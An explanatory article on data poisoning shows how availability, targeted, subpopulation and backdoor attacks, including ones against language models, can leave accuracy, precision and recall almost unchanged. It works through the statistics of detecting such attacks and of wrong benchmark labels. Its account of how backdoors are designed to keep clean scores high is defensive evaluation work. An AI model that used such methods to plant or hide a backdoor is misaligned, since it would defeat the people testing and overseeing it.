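# Data poisoning that accuracy, precision and recall do not show

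## What the scores measure and what data poisoning changes

Data poisoning is the corruption of the data used to train or test a machine-learning model. A model learns its behaviour from examples, such as emails marked as spam or legitimate, or photographs labelled with what they show. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore change the model without touching its code. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

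NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process, but it lists several real cases. Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016 after users poisoned it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter to let their other mail through. On VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files, somebody submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, and the service began to misclassify that family. The attackers relied on the fact that all three systems kept learning from new data after their release.

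Someone who receives a finished model usually sees none of its training examples, only a few scores, most often accuracy, precision and recall. Data poisoning can lower these scores or leave them almost unchanged, depending on what they count.

### From examples to scores

Developers normally divide their examples into three parts. They use the training data to train the model, the validation data to compare versions and tune settings, and the test data to measure how the finished model does on new examples. Validation and test data together make up the evaluation data. *Datasets*, a page in Google's machine-learning course, recommends testing on examples that weren't used in training, and describes the traditional way to get them, which is to split one original dataset. Splitting keeps a model from scoring well just by memorizing its training examples, but it doesn't remove mistakes already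 in the original dataset, which end up in every part.

Each test example carries a label, the recorded right answer, and scoring consists of comparing the model's answers with the labels. For a yes-or-no question there are four possible outcomes, and a table that counts them is a confusion matrix. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains it with a spam filter, where "positive" means spam. Suppose a filter sorts 1,000 test emails, 100 of them with the label "spam":

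| | Label: spam | Label: legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter sends it to the spam folder** | 80 true positives | 10 false positives |
| **Filter delivers it to the inbox** | 20 false negatives | 890 true negatives |

Accuracy is the share of all emails that the filter sorted correctly: (80 + 890) / 1,000, or 97%. Precision is the share of emails in the spam folder that are spam: 80 / (80 + 10), or 88.9%. Recall is the share of spam that the filter caught: 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 84.2%. The harmonic mean is an average that stays close to the lower number when the two are far apart.

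Researchers use precision and recall because accuracy alone can make a bad model look good. As Google points out, if only 1% of cases are positive, a model that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate but useless. Its recall is zero because it finds none of the positive cases. When there are more than two classes, such as the ten digits, researchers often compute precision, recall and F1 for each class and average the results, adding the prefix "macro" to the names of the averages.

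### Three assumptions behind a good score

To read 97% as a sign that the filter deserves trust, one has to assume three things that the arithmetic does not supply.

One assumption, the label assumption, is that the test labels are right. We fill the four cells by comparing the filter's output with the labels, even when the labels are wrong. Suppose somebody changes the labels of the 20 missed spam emails to "legitimate". The filter has not changed, but the 20 false negatives become true negatives, so recall rises from 80% to 100% and accuracy from 97% to 99%.

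The resemblance assumption is that the test inputs are like the ones the model will receive in use. A filter that does well on one company's ordinary mail may do badly on mail in another language. It may also do badly on messages that an adversary has written to evade it, and a test set of ordinary mail contains no such messages.

The last assumption, the averaging assumption, is that an average over inputs is what matters. Each of the 100 spam emails has the same weight in the recall figure, whether it advertises watches or imitates the recipient's bank. A manager who would accept 20 missed emails scattered at random might not accept 20 from one fraudster. Choosing between precision and recall helps when one type of mistake is more harmful than the other, but not when the harm from a single type of mistake varies between inputs.

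### What the attacker wants

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes attacks by the inputs on which the attacker wants the model to fail and those on which the attacker wants it to keep working.

In an availability attack, the attacker wants to make the model worse on all inputs. NIST describes an early case in which Nelson and colleagues poisoned a spam filter's training data with spam emails that also contained long sequences of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on such emails learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate messages, so false positives rise and precision falls.

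A targeted attack changes the model's answers on one or a few chosen inputs and leaves its other answers unchanged. The attacker has to know these inputs in advance but doesn't need to alter them when the model is used. For example, an attacker who wants one particular message to get past the filter can send it as written.

A subpopulation attack, which Jagielski and colleagues introduced, lies between the two. It makes the model fail on one natural group of inputs and work normally on the others. The group may share a recorded feature, such as an age bracket or an occupation, or it may be a cluster of inputs that a neural network represents similarly. Unlike a targeted attack, it works on members of the group that the attacker has never seen.

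A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only in the presence of a trigger, which can be a pattern, a phrase or a circumstance. The classic demonstration is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which built a classifier of US street signs that mistook stop signs for speed limits when they had a special sticker on them. The attacker wants the model to keep working on all natural inputs but fail on the same inputs when the trigger is added. In the usual attack, someone therefore has to tamper first with the training data and later with the input.

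With language models, these last two kinds can be hard to tell apart. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) counts sentence structure and writing style among the possible triggers. It also covers attacks in which the attacker adds nothing to the input and expects the model to misbehave on every text of a chosen type. If that type is, for example, "texts about political issues", the attack is more like a subpopulation attack than like one triggered by a sticker on a stop sign.

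Researchers report two numbers for such attacks. The clean test score is accuracy, precision, recall or a benchmark result, measured on unaltered inputs with correct labels. The attack success rate is the share of targeted or triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compute this rate for a backdoor in an image classifier. They stamp the trigger on test images that do not belong to the attacker's chosen class and count how many the model assigns to that class. For models that write text, a yes-or-no score may be too coarse. Fendley and colleagues allow each output a score between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity, and average the scores.

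An attack success rate above zero does not prove an attack, because an unpoisoned model can make the same errors. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports that image classifiers trained on entirely correct labels classified 0.1% of truck images with a trigger as deer and 6.1% of dog images with a trigger as cats. An attack success rate is therefore meaningful only when compared with the rate for an unpoisoned model.

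### What the attacker alters

Attackers can pursue the same aim by different methods, which Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort by the part of the example that changes. In label flipping, the attacker gives some examples a wrong label and leaves the inputs unchanged. In a clean-label attack, the attacker keeps the labels and changes the inputs so slightly that a person would still agree with the labels. Most backdoor attacks change both, adding a trigger to an image and changing its label to the attacker's chosen class.

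NIST calls clean-label attacks a realistic threat, because often the attacker supplies the inputs and someone else supplies the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware, and antivirus software then labels the file.

An attacker's goal and method vary independently. Zhao and colleagues describe an attack named FLIP that plants a backdoor by changing only the labels. Mislabeling 2% of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, was enough for an almost perfect attack success rate. A dataset may therefore be poisoned even if its images are untouched. Other attacks may poison a dataset while leaving every label correct.

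### Accidents, and corruption of the test itself

Zhao and colleagues define data poisoning as the deliberate corruption of training data, which is the usual definition among researchers who study attacks. For someone who has to judge a model by its scores, this definition is too narrow because it excludes evaluation data. The scores depend just as much on that data, and an attacker who can write to the training file may also be able to write to the evaluation file.

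Wrong labels also arise without an attacker, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button or a written guideline puts a borderline case in the wrong class. "Label error" means that the recorded answer is wrong, whether by accident or on purpose. A wrong label affects training in the same way whatever its cause. But intent matters for what to expect from the rest of the data, because an attacker chooses which examples to corrupt and can choose the ones that do the most harm for the least change in the scores.

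The location of the wrong labels matters more. If they are only in the training data, the model may learn something false, but a correct test set can reveal it. If they are only in the test data, some of a good model's correct predictions are counted as errors. A shared label error, where the same kind of wrong label is in both sets, is harder to detect. Suppose that staff have marked one type of fraudulent invoice as legitimate throughout the company's mail archive, and the developers split that archive into training and test data. The filter learns to deliver these invoices. Because the test data also labels them as legitimate, each delivered invoice is counted in the table as a true negative.

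The following table sets out which assumption fails in each case.

| Corruption | Where the model or the test goes wrong | Assumption that fails | Usual effect on the reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability attack | On inputs of every kind | None | They fall |
| Targeted attack | On one or a few chosen inputs | Averaging | Almost none |
| Subpopulation attack | On one natural group | Averaging | Small if the group is small |
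| Backdoor | On inputs with the trigger | Resemblance | Almost none |
| Label errors in the test data only | In the marking | Label | They usually fall, but chosen errors can raise them |
| Shared label error | In the model and in the marking | Label | They stay high |

The entries for targeted attacks and backdoors follow *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), which explains that average accuracy looks normal after a targeted attack because only a single input is affected, and after a backdoor attack because the clean test data do not contain the trigger. The two explanations can overlap. The input chosen for a targeted attack will seldom be in the test set, so the test data also fail to resemble what was attacked, as they do when they happen to leave out an affected subpopulation. How much damage an average can hide can be calculated from the sizes of the affected group and the test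 set.

### The poisoning that does show

Availability attacks are the exception in the table. NIST says developers can usually detect them by watching the standard metrics, because the attacks cause a large drop. Khan and Abusaqer measured the effect of wrong labels on three simple kinds of classifier. They trained the classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits, after giving randomly chosen images a random wrong label, and tested them on 2,000 images with correct labels. With 20% of the training labels wrong, accuracy fell from 90.05% to 83% for logistic regression and from 84% to 79.05% for a linear support vector machine. Macro-F1 fell by about as much. Random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. When Khan and Abusaqer planted backdoors in the same three kinds of model, clean accuracy on the digits changed by at most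 about 1.2 points.

These experiments are small and use old-fashioned models and one fixed random seed, so the exact figures are not very reliable. On a second dataset, of clothing images, the support vector machine did slightly worse with 10% wrong labels than with 20%, which is probably noise. The difference between the two attacks is too large to be noise.

Only someone who knows the earlier score can see a drop. With 5% of the labels wrong, logistic regression reached 87.65% on the digits instead of 90.05%. The developers who trained both versions can see the difference, but a buyer who sees only the lower figure has no reason to think it should be higher. A mild availability attack can therefore go unnoticed even though it lowers the score. The remedy is to compare the model with one trained on data known to be sound. With targeted attacks, subpopulation attacks, backdoors and shared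 label errors, both models may have similar scores, so the comparison cannot rule these problems out.

### Unchanged scores as a design goal

Attackers often design poisoning to leave the scores unchanged, so the accuracy that a buyer reads as a sign of quality can also be a sign of a well-made attack. Fendley and colleagues, who reviewed 65 papers on attacks against language models, list "clean performance" among the measures attackers use to judge their work. The poisoned model should do about as well as the original on ordinary data, so that nobody becomes suspicious. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) likewise treats accuracy on clean inputs as a measure of a backdoor's stealth.

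The idea goes back at least to *BadNets*, in which Gu and colleagues imagine a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model. The customer does not fully trust the firm and accepts the model only if its accuracy on a private validation set meets a target. A dishonest trainer's first goal is to meet that target, because otherwise the customer will reject the model and the backdoor will never be used. The trainer can do this without seeing the validation set, by training a model that is good at the task and also has the backdoor.

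In earlier work, Shen and colleagues showed that an attacker who poisons 10% of the data in a collaborative training scheme can make a model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. Gu and colleagues thought this attack would likely be detected because the model would perform poorly on a validation set, and that such a model would be unlikely to reach production.

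## Calculating how much damage the scores could hide

If every test label is correct, how much harm poisoning can do without showing up in accuracy, precision or recall depends mostly on how many test inputs it affects. The next section covers wrong test labels.

### The bound by share of inputs

Take a model trained on clean data and a model trained on a poisoned version of the same data, and test both on the same inputs. Suppose that they give the same answers except on a share p of those inputs. The other inputs add equally to both accuracies and cancel out when we subtract one from the other. On the affected inputs, let a be the clean model's accuracy and b the poisoned model's. Then

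fall in accuracy = p × (a − b).

Since a is at most 1 and b is at least 0, accuracy falls by at most p. It falls by exactly p only if the clean model gets every affected input right and the poisoned model gets them all wrong. If poisoning affects one input in a thousand, accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, however harmful the mistakes are.

In practice, poisoning also disturbs some of the model's other answers. Jagielski and colleagues call this collateral damage, and call the damage on the chosen inputs target damage. If the chosen inputs are a fraction p of the total, and accuracy falls by t on them and by c on the rest, overall accuracy falls by p × t + (1 − p) × c. When p is small, c affects the total far more than t does. For example, if the chosen inputs are 0.1% of the total, losing half a percentage point on the rest lowers overall accuracy about five times as much as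 total failure on the chosen inputs. An attacker who wants to avoid notice therefore has to limit the collateral damage, but can make the target damage as large as possible.

The same bound holds for recall, except that recall is calculated only over the positive cases. If the affected inputs make up 1% of the positives, recall can fall by one percentage point even if those inputs are a much smaller share of the whole test set.

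### A malware detector that loses one family

Suppose a developer tests a malware detector on 10,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious. Ten of the malicious files belong to one family, a group of related malicious programs, and the detector catches all ten. An attacker then poisons the training data. The retrained detector misses those ten files and gives the same answers as before on the other 9,990.

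| | Clean detector | Poisoned detector |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 950 | 940 |
| False negatives | 50 | 60 |
| False positives | 45 | 45 |
| True negatives | 8,955 | 8,955 |
| Accuracy | 99.05% | 98.95% |
| Precision | 95.48% | 95.43% |
| Recall | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| Recall on the family | 100% | 0% |

Accuracy falls by 0.1 points, exactly the bound, because the ten files are 0.1% of the test set. Recall falls by 1 point because they are 1% of the malicious files. Precision hardly changes because it is calculated only from the files the detector flags, which no longer include those ten. A detector with no false alarms would have 100% precision however many families it missed, as long as it caught at least one malicious file. If the attacker had instead made the detector flag ten harmless files from one software company, recall would have stayed at 95.0% and precision would have fallen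 to 950 / 1,005, or 94.53%.

This kind of attack is realistic. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes earlier work in which poisoning hid chosen malware from a detector without much effect on its other results.

The example also makes the damage easier to detect than it usually would be, because a family that makes up 1% of all malware is unusually large. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset with 1,616,000 malicious files in its training and test sets. One per cent of that would be about 16,000 files, but only 12 of the 6,787 families identified have more than 10,000, and 3,124 have five or fewer. For most families, missing every file would therefore lower recall by far less than one percentage point.

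### Sampling error

A fall of one point in recall might look like something a careful buyer would notice. But the measured recall depends partly on which malicious files happened to be in the test set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger population and gives the usual formula for the standard error of a score s measured on n questions:

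standard error = √(s × (1 − s) / n).

The standard error of the clean detector's recall is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or 0.69 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 1.35 points, so the interval runs from 93.65% to 96.35%. The poisoned detector's recall of 94.0% is inside that interval. The falls in accuracy and precision are also smaller than their margins of about 0.19 and 1.29 points.

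A bigger test set narrows the margin slowly. Bringing the margin for recall down to one percentage point takes about 1,825 malicious files. For a family a tenth as common, the margin would have to be a tenth as wide, which takes a hundred times as many files.

Even these margins are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that the test files are independent, and a detector that misses one member of a family will often miss others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a standard correction, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average size of a group of related items and ρ is the correlation within groups. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the variance almost doubles and the margin for recall grows from 1.35 to about 1.86 points. Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on a reading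 test with many questions about each passage. The problem is apparently common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

### Comparing with a clean model on the same files

Someone who has a clean detector can compare it with the suspect detector much more precisely by running both on the same files. If the two were tested on different sets of 1,000 malicious files, both recall figures would have sampling error, and the difference would have to exceed about 2 points to stand out. When both classify the same files, neither gets an easier set, and only the files on which they disagree affect the comparison.

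The example has ten such files, and the clean detector is right on all of them. Miller's formula for paired differences gives a fall in recall of 1.0 point, with a margin of about 0.62, so the interval excludes zero. McNemar's test, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains for pairs of classifiers, leads to the same conclusion. It compares the number of files that only one model gets right with the number that only the other gets right. If the two models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance that the same model would be right on all ten files would be 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.2%. Opening the ten files would then show that they all belong to one family.

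Pairing usually helps less than this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) considers a test of 164 programming problems on which a language model scores about 50%. Two models tested on separate sets of that size would have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Testing them on the same problems reduces the required difference to 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reports a simulated comparison in which McNemar's test had about a 25% chance of detecting a real difference with 500 test items and nearly an 80% chance with 2,000.

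The malware example was easy because the two detectors agreed on everything else, which separately trained models seldom do. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that two models trained on the same dataset can often disagree because training involves chance. Companies call this disagreement "churn". In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of several medical image classifiers, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. The copies disagreed on 1.2% of the images for one blood cell classifier and on half of them for one breast ultrasound classifier.

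Lockfisch and colleagues also cite a rule of thumb that two separately trained copies of a well-calibrated model disagree about as often as each is wrong. The malware detector is wrong on 0.95% of files, so even without poisoning, a clean copy would disagree with it on about 95 files, roughly half in each direction. Poisoning adds ten disagreements in one direction, but chance alone shifts the balance between the two directions by about ten, so the total would no longer reveal the attack. The malware family that the poisoned detector misses would still stand out if somebody sorted the disagreements by family. Several clean copies would also help, because if they all agree on a file and the suspect model differs, the difference is less likely to be ordinary variation between training runs.

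The bigger difficulty is getting a clean model. Developers who had a training set they knew to be clean would normally have used it from the start. Jagielski and colleagues point out that large training sets come from many sources, not all of which can be trusted. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Google trained word-prediction models on data from Android phones. An earlier version of a model may have learned from the same poisoned archive, and a buyer often has neither the training data nor the money to retrain. A rival supplier's model can serve as a rough substitute, but its results will differ on many more files for reasons unrelated to poisoning, and it may have learned from the same public data.

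### When the test set contains no affected input

So far the test set has included the files that the poisoned detector misses. It may not. Let p now be the share of affected inputs in the population from which the tester draws. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss them with probability

(1 − p)^n.

If p, the share of inputs affected, is 0.01% and the tester draws 10,000 inputs at random, the chance that none of them is affected is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. With 1,000 inputs, the chance is about 90%. The clean and poisoned models would have identical scores on a test set with no affected inputs. If a malware family has five files in all of EMBER2024, a random sample of 1,000 malicious files has a more than 99% chance of containing none of them.

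The same formula can also show how common a failure could be if the tester has seen none. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients, as a reminder that an operation with no complications so far may still be risky. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of trials without a failure needed for each limit: 29 for a failure rate below 10%, 299 for below 1%, and 2,995 for below 0.1%.

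Many failures can therefore remain even when a test finds none. If a tester finds no failures of a particular kind in 10,000 files, the failure rate could still be 0.03%, or 3,000 failures a day for a service that scans ten million files a day. The uncertainty is greater for small groups. The clean detector caught all ten files of the family, but that only shows that it misses less than about 26% of such files.

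The rule assumes that the test inputs are independent and come from the same population as the inputs in use, and a backdoor violates the second assumption. If the trigger is a special sticker or an odd string of characters, its share of an ordinary test set is zero. The chance of missing it is then (1 − 0)^n = 1, however large the number of test inputs n is. A trigger that was rare in the past may not stay rare, because the attacker decides when to use it.

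Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of a result from a bad model by its probability from an acceptable one. If a bad model fails a single trial with probability q₁ and an acceptable one with probability q₀, then n trials without a failure have a likelihood ratio of ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))^n. When the trigger is absent, a backdoor does not change the chance of failure, so q₁ equals q₀, the ratio is 1, and the tester learns nothing about the backdoor. By contrast, if a test fails 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single pass gives a ratio of 1/9. Kaur calculates that if bad models failed on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones on one in 2,000, a passive test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence.

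In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used automated tools to modify real malware so that it looked harmless to detectors but still worked. A detector trained on clean data had an F1 score of 0.996 on ordinary test files and missed 26.1% of the modified malware. When modified malware labelled as harmless made up 0.5% of the training data, F1 stayed at 0.996, but the share of modified malware that the detector missed rose to 92.8%. The experiment simulates a developer who labels new files with another detector that the modified malware has already fooled, so an attacker would not need to change any labels.

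The training files in this experiment were very similar to one another, and even before the poisoning, the F1 score was a poor guide to how well the detector would work on other malware. On a second, more varied collection, the unpoisoned detector had an F1 of only 0.43. The size of the effect may therefore differ for other detectors. But the label clearly mattered, because when Košťál and Jureček added the modified files with the correct label, the detector generally became better at catching such malware.

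### F1, macro averages, ROC area and calibration

The four metrics commonly recommended when accuracy looks unreliable are calculated from the same test inputs as accuracy, so none of them can reveal a trigger that those inputs don't contain. They do give different weights to the failures that those inputs produce.

F1 leaves out true negatives, so the 8,955 harmless files that the detector classifies correctly do not dilute its mistakes. In the malware example, F1 falls from 95.24% to 94.71%, about five times as much as accuracy but only half as much as recall. F1 is good for detecting a model that ignores a rare class, but much less useful when the model fails on a small part of that class.

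Macro averages give every class the same weight. If the malware came from 20 families and the developer averaged recall over them, a fall in one family's recall from 100% to zero would lower the average by 5 points, even if that family had only ten files. This makes the macro average the most promising of the four for subpopulation attacks, though a recall figure based on ten files is very uncertain. But it only works if the affected group is one of the classes. The detector in the example has two classes, "malicious" and "harmless", and its macro-F1 falls by just 0.3 points. Macro averages can also miss backdoors. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiments, a logistic regression model trained on digits with a 5% backdoor had a macro-F1 of 89.92%, compared with 89.85% for the clean model, and an attack success rate of 98.56%.

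The area under the ROC curve measures how well a model ranks its inputs. Most detectors give each file a suspicion score and flag the files above some threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of malicious files caught against the share of harmless files flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This measure can reveal an availability attack that disrupts the ranking, even if someone has adjusted the threshold to make accuracy look acceptable. But if poisoning affects 1% of the malicious files, the area can fall by at most 0.01. The detector flags only 0.5% of harmless files, so a malicious file whose score drops to just below the threshold still ranks above about 99.5% of them. If all ten files of the family dropped to that point, the detector would miss every one, but the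 area would fall by no more than 0.00005.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated probabilities and what happens. If a well-calibrated detector gives each file in a group a 90% chance of being malicious, about 90% of them are. A common summary is expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting the files into bins by stated probability and averaging the gap between the stated and actual shares of malicious files, weighted by the number of files in each bin. Calibration may reveal randomly flipped labels that accuracy misses. A model trained on data with 20% wrong labels can learn to give even obvious cases only an 80% chance of belonging to their true class, which makes it underconfident on a correctly labelled test set. Calibration is a weak check for the lost family, however. If the detector used to give the ten files a 99% chance of being malicious and now gives them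 a 99% chance of being harmless, they join about 9,000 other files in the "almost certainly harmless" bin, and the expected calibration error rises by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

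## Checking whether the test labels are corrupted too

The calculations so far assumed correct test labels. A tester should check these labels first, because later measurements also rely on them. For example, calculating recall separately for one malware family requires knowing which of its files are malicious, so the result will be wrong if those labels are wrong.

### Wrong labels can lower a score or raise it

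Suppose a two-class model is right on a share a of the test items, and a share e of the labels are wrong. If the wrong labels fall on items at random, the model agrees with the label in two situations. Both can be right, which happens on a share a(1 − e) of the items, or both can be wrong, which happens on (1 − a)e. So

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

For a = 95% and e = 5%, this gives 90.25% + 0.25% = 90.5%. At that error rate, even a perfect model would score only 95%. Random label errors may lead a buyer to reject a good model, but they don't make a bad one look good.

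Measured recall can be too high when the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels. Suppose 1,000 test items are truly positive, but 100 of them are labeled negative. Similar items are mislabeled the same way in the training data, so the detector learns to classify them as negative. It catches 855 of the 900 correctly labeled positives. Its measured recall is 855/900, or 95%, because recall counts only items labeled positive, but its true recall is 855/1,000, or 85.5%. In general, if a share s of the positives is mislabeled and the model always repeats the error, true recall is measured recall times (1 − s).

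A better detector would score worse on this test. The table compares the detector above with one that flags the 100 items but is otherwise identical. Both wrongly flag 45 truly negative items.

| | Detector that repeats the error | Detector that catches the 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Measured recall | 855/900 = 95% | 855/900 = 95% |
| True recall | 855/1,000 = 85.5% | 955/1,000 = 95.5% |
| Measured precision | 855/900 = 95% | 855/1,000 = 85.5% |
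| True precision | 855/900 = 95% | 955/1,000 = 95.5% |
| Measured accuracy | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| True accuracy | 98.1% | 99.1% |

One formula covers both random and shared errors. Let q be the share of wrongly labelled items on which the model repeats the wrong label. On these items the test marks it right with frequency q, although it is really right with frequency 1 − q. On all other items the marking is correct. Hence

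measured accuracy − true accuracy = (2q − 1) × e.

With random errors, q is the model's ordinary error rate. For the 95% accurate model it is 5%, and the score falls by 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5 points. When the model always repeats the error, q is 100% and the score rises by e. At q = 50%, the score doesn't change.

The same thing happens when developers split a poisoned pool at random. Suppose an attacker has added a trigger to 1% of the examples in a two-class pool and given each of them a wrong label. About 1% of the test set then has the trigger and a wrong label. If a backdoored model is right on 95% of ordinary inputs and always gives the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, its measured accuracy is 0.99 × 95% + 1%, or 95.05%, while its true accuracy on the same items is 94.05%. An unpoisoned model that ignores the trigger and is right on 95% of all inputs would score 94.1% on this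 test, almost a point lower than the backdoored model.

This test set includes the triggered examples, so anyone who relabels them will notice that their labels are wrong. Relabeling would not reveal a clean-label attack, because the poisoned examples in such an attack are labeled correctly.

### How often models repeat wrong labels

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), the best-known study of wrong test labels, examined ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. It used a statistical method called confident learning to flag suspicious labels. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest collections, where they reviewed only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were judged wrong,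 which implies that at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches.

When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the ranking of 34 image classifiers hardly changed. But on the wrongly labelled images alone, the ranking almost reversed. NASNet, a large network, ranked first with those images' original labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned to reproduce the labellers' mistakes more closely.

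They then simulated noisier test sets by removing correctly labelled images. In the original set, 2.9% of the images had a wrong label that the workers could correct. When that share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 became more accurate than the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, although ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original labels. On CIFAR-10, a smaller network similarly overtook a larger one after a rise of 5 percentage points.

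The reversal may be partly due to how the images were selected. An ImageNet image entered the "correctable" group only if workers preferred the label that confident learning suggested, and those suggestions came from a ResNet-50. That network, which rose from 20th to 2nd, and others similar to it were therefore likely to do well on the corrected labels.

In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) avoided this problem by having people inspect everything. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as "letter" and "invoice". Seven student volunteers spent about two years on the review and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. About half of the mislabelled pages fitted none of the categories. The errors were also systematic, since 84% of the "letters" that received a new category were memos.

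The reviewers gave a new category to 1,166 test pages. LayoutLMv3, a model that reads a page's text, layout and image, repeated the old label on 75.8% of them and gave the corrected one on 15.7%. A simple classifier based on word counts repeated the old label on 56.8%. Scoring against the old labels raised LayoutLMv3's accuracy by about 1.9 points on the pages that had a usable label. Among the models trained on this collection, only LayoutLMv3 and Donut, the two most accurate models under the original labels, scored lower after the correction. This supports the claim that better models are better at repeating errors, and here no model was used to select which labels to check.

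The test set also understated the harm. After retraining on corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 gained 2.7 points on the test set but 13.5 points on 1,002 pages from other sources, where its accuracy rose from 83.7% to 97.2%. Nearly all of the larger gain came from handwritten pages. The versions trained on the original labels recognized between 16% and 31% of these pages, while the retrained versions recognized 93%.

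A model can repeat a wrong label only if something in the input predicts it. In RVL-CDIP, one such predictor is an identification code that lawyers stamped on the pages. The code shows where a page sat in the archive, which is related to its label, so the stamps worked rather like a trigger, though nobody had planted them for that purpose. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, image models lost 11.6 to 18.3 points on pages whose label was doubtful or could not be corrected, and only 2.2 to 3.6 points on the rest.

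### Corrections that the overall score does not register

CICIDS2017 is a popular collection of simulated network traffic for testing intrusion detectors. Its creators labelled traffic by address and time, so any connection between an attacking and a victim machine during an attack counted as part of the attack. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found that many of these connections had failed and carried no attack. In the botnet traffic, the controller had rejected two out of three connection attempts from infected machines. The software that divided the traffic into connections also ended many of them too early, and the leftover packets made up 25.9% of all records.

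Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the records and trained a random forest on the original and corrected versions. Overall accuracy, precision and recall were all 0.99 both before and after the correction. Recall for botnet traffic rose from 0.45 to 0.99, and precision for password-guessing attacks on websites rose from 0.70 to 1.00. The botnet class had fewer than 2,000 of the more than two million records, so even this large change did not show in the overall scores.

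Here a shared label error lowered the score of the affected class, probably because failed botnet connections look much like harmless failed connections, so the model couldn't reproduce the labels reliably. The model had learned to recognize failed connections instead of botnet traffic.

The opposite error is more dangerous. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports that some attacks in the same collection took place but were labelled incorrectly. If such attacks are labelled benign in both the training and test data, measured recall is too high. Corrected releases need checking too. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) starts from a corrected version of CICIDS2017 and still removes exact duplicates and identical records with conflicting labels.

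### Errors in language-model benchmarks

Language-model benchmarks have similar problems. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic language model, collects several recent audits. Gema and colleagues estimated in 2025 that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, contain errors. They also reported that accounting for these errors can change the ranking of models in the worst-affected subjects. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, revised 28 of its 89 tasks in one update.

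Errors can also spread from one benchmark to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a method from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of answers. Of the items the method flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective answer, compared with 3% of the others. Some errors had come unchanged from older datasets. Two benchmarks derived from the same dataset may therefore agree because they contain the same mistakes.

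Programming benchmarks use software tests instead of labels. A model submits a code change, which counts as correct if it passes the tests. A test that is too strict rejects correct code, just as a wrong label marks a correct answer as wrong, while one that is too lenient accepts incorrect code and raises the score.

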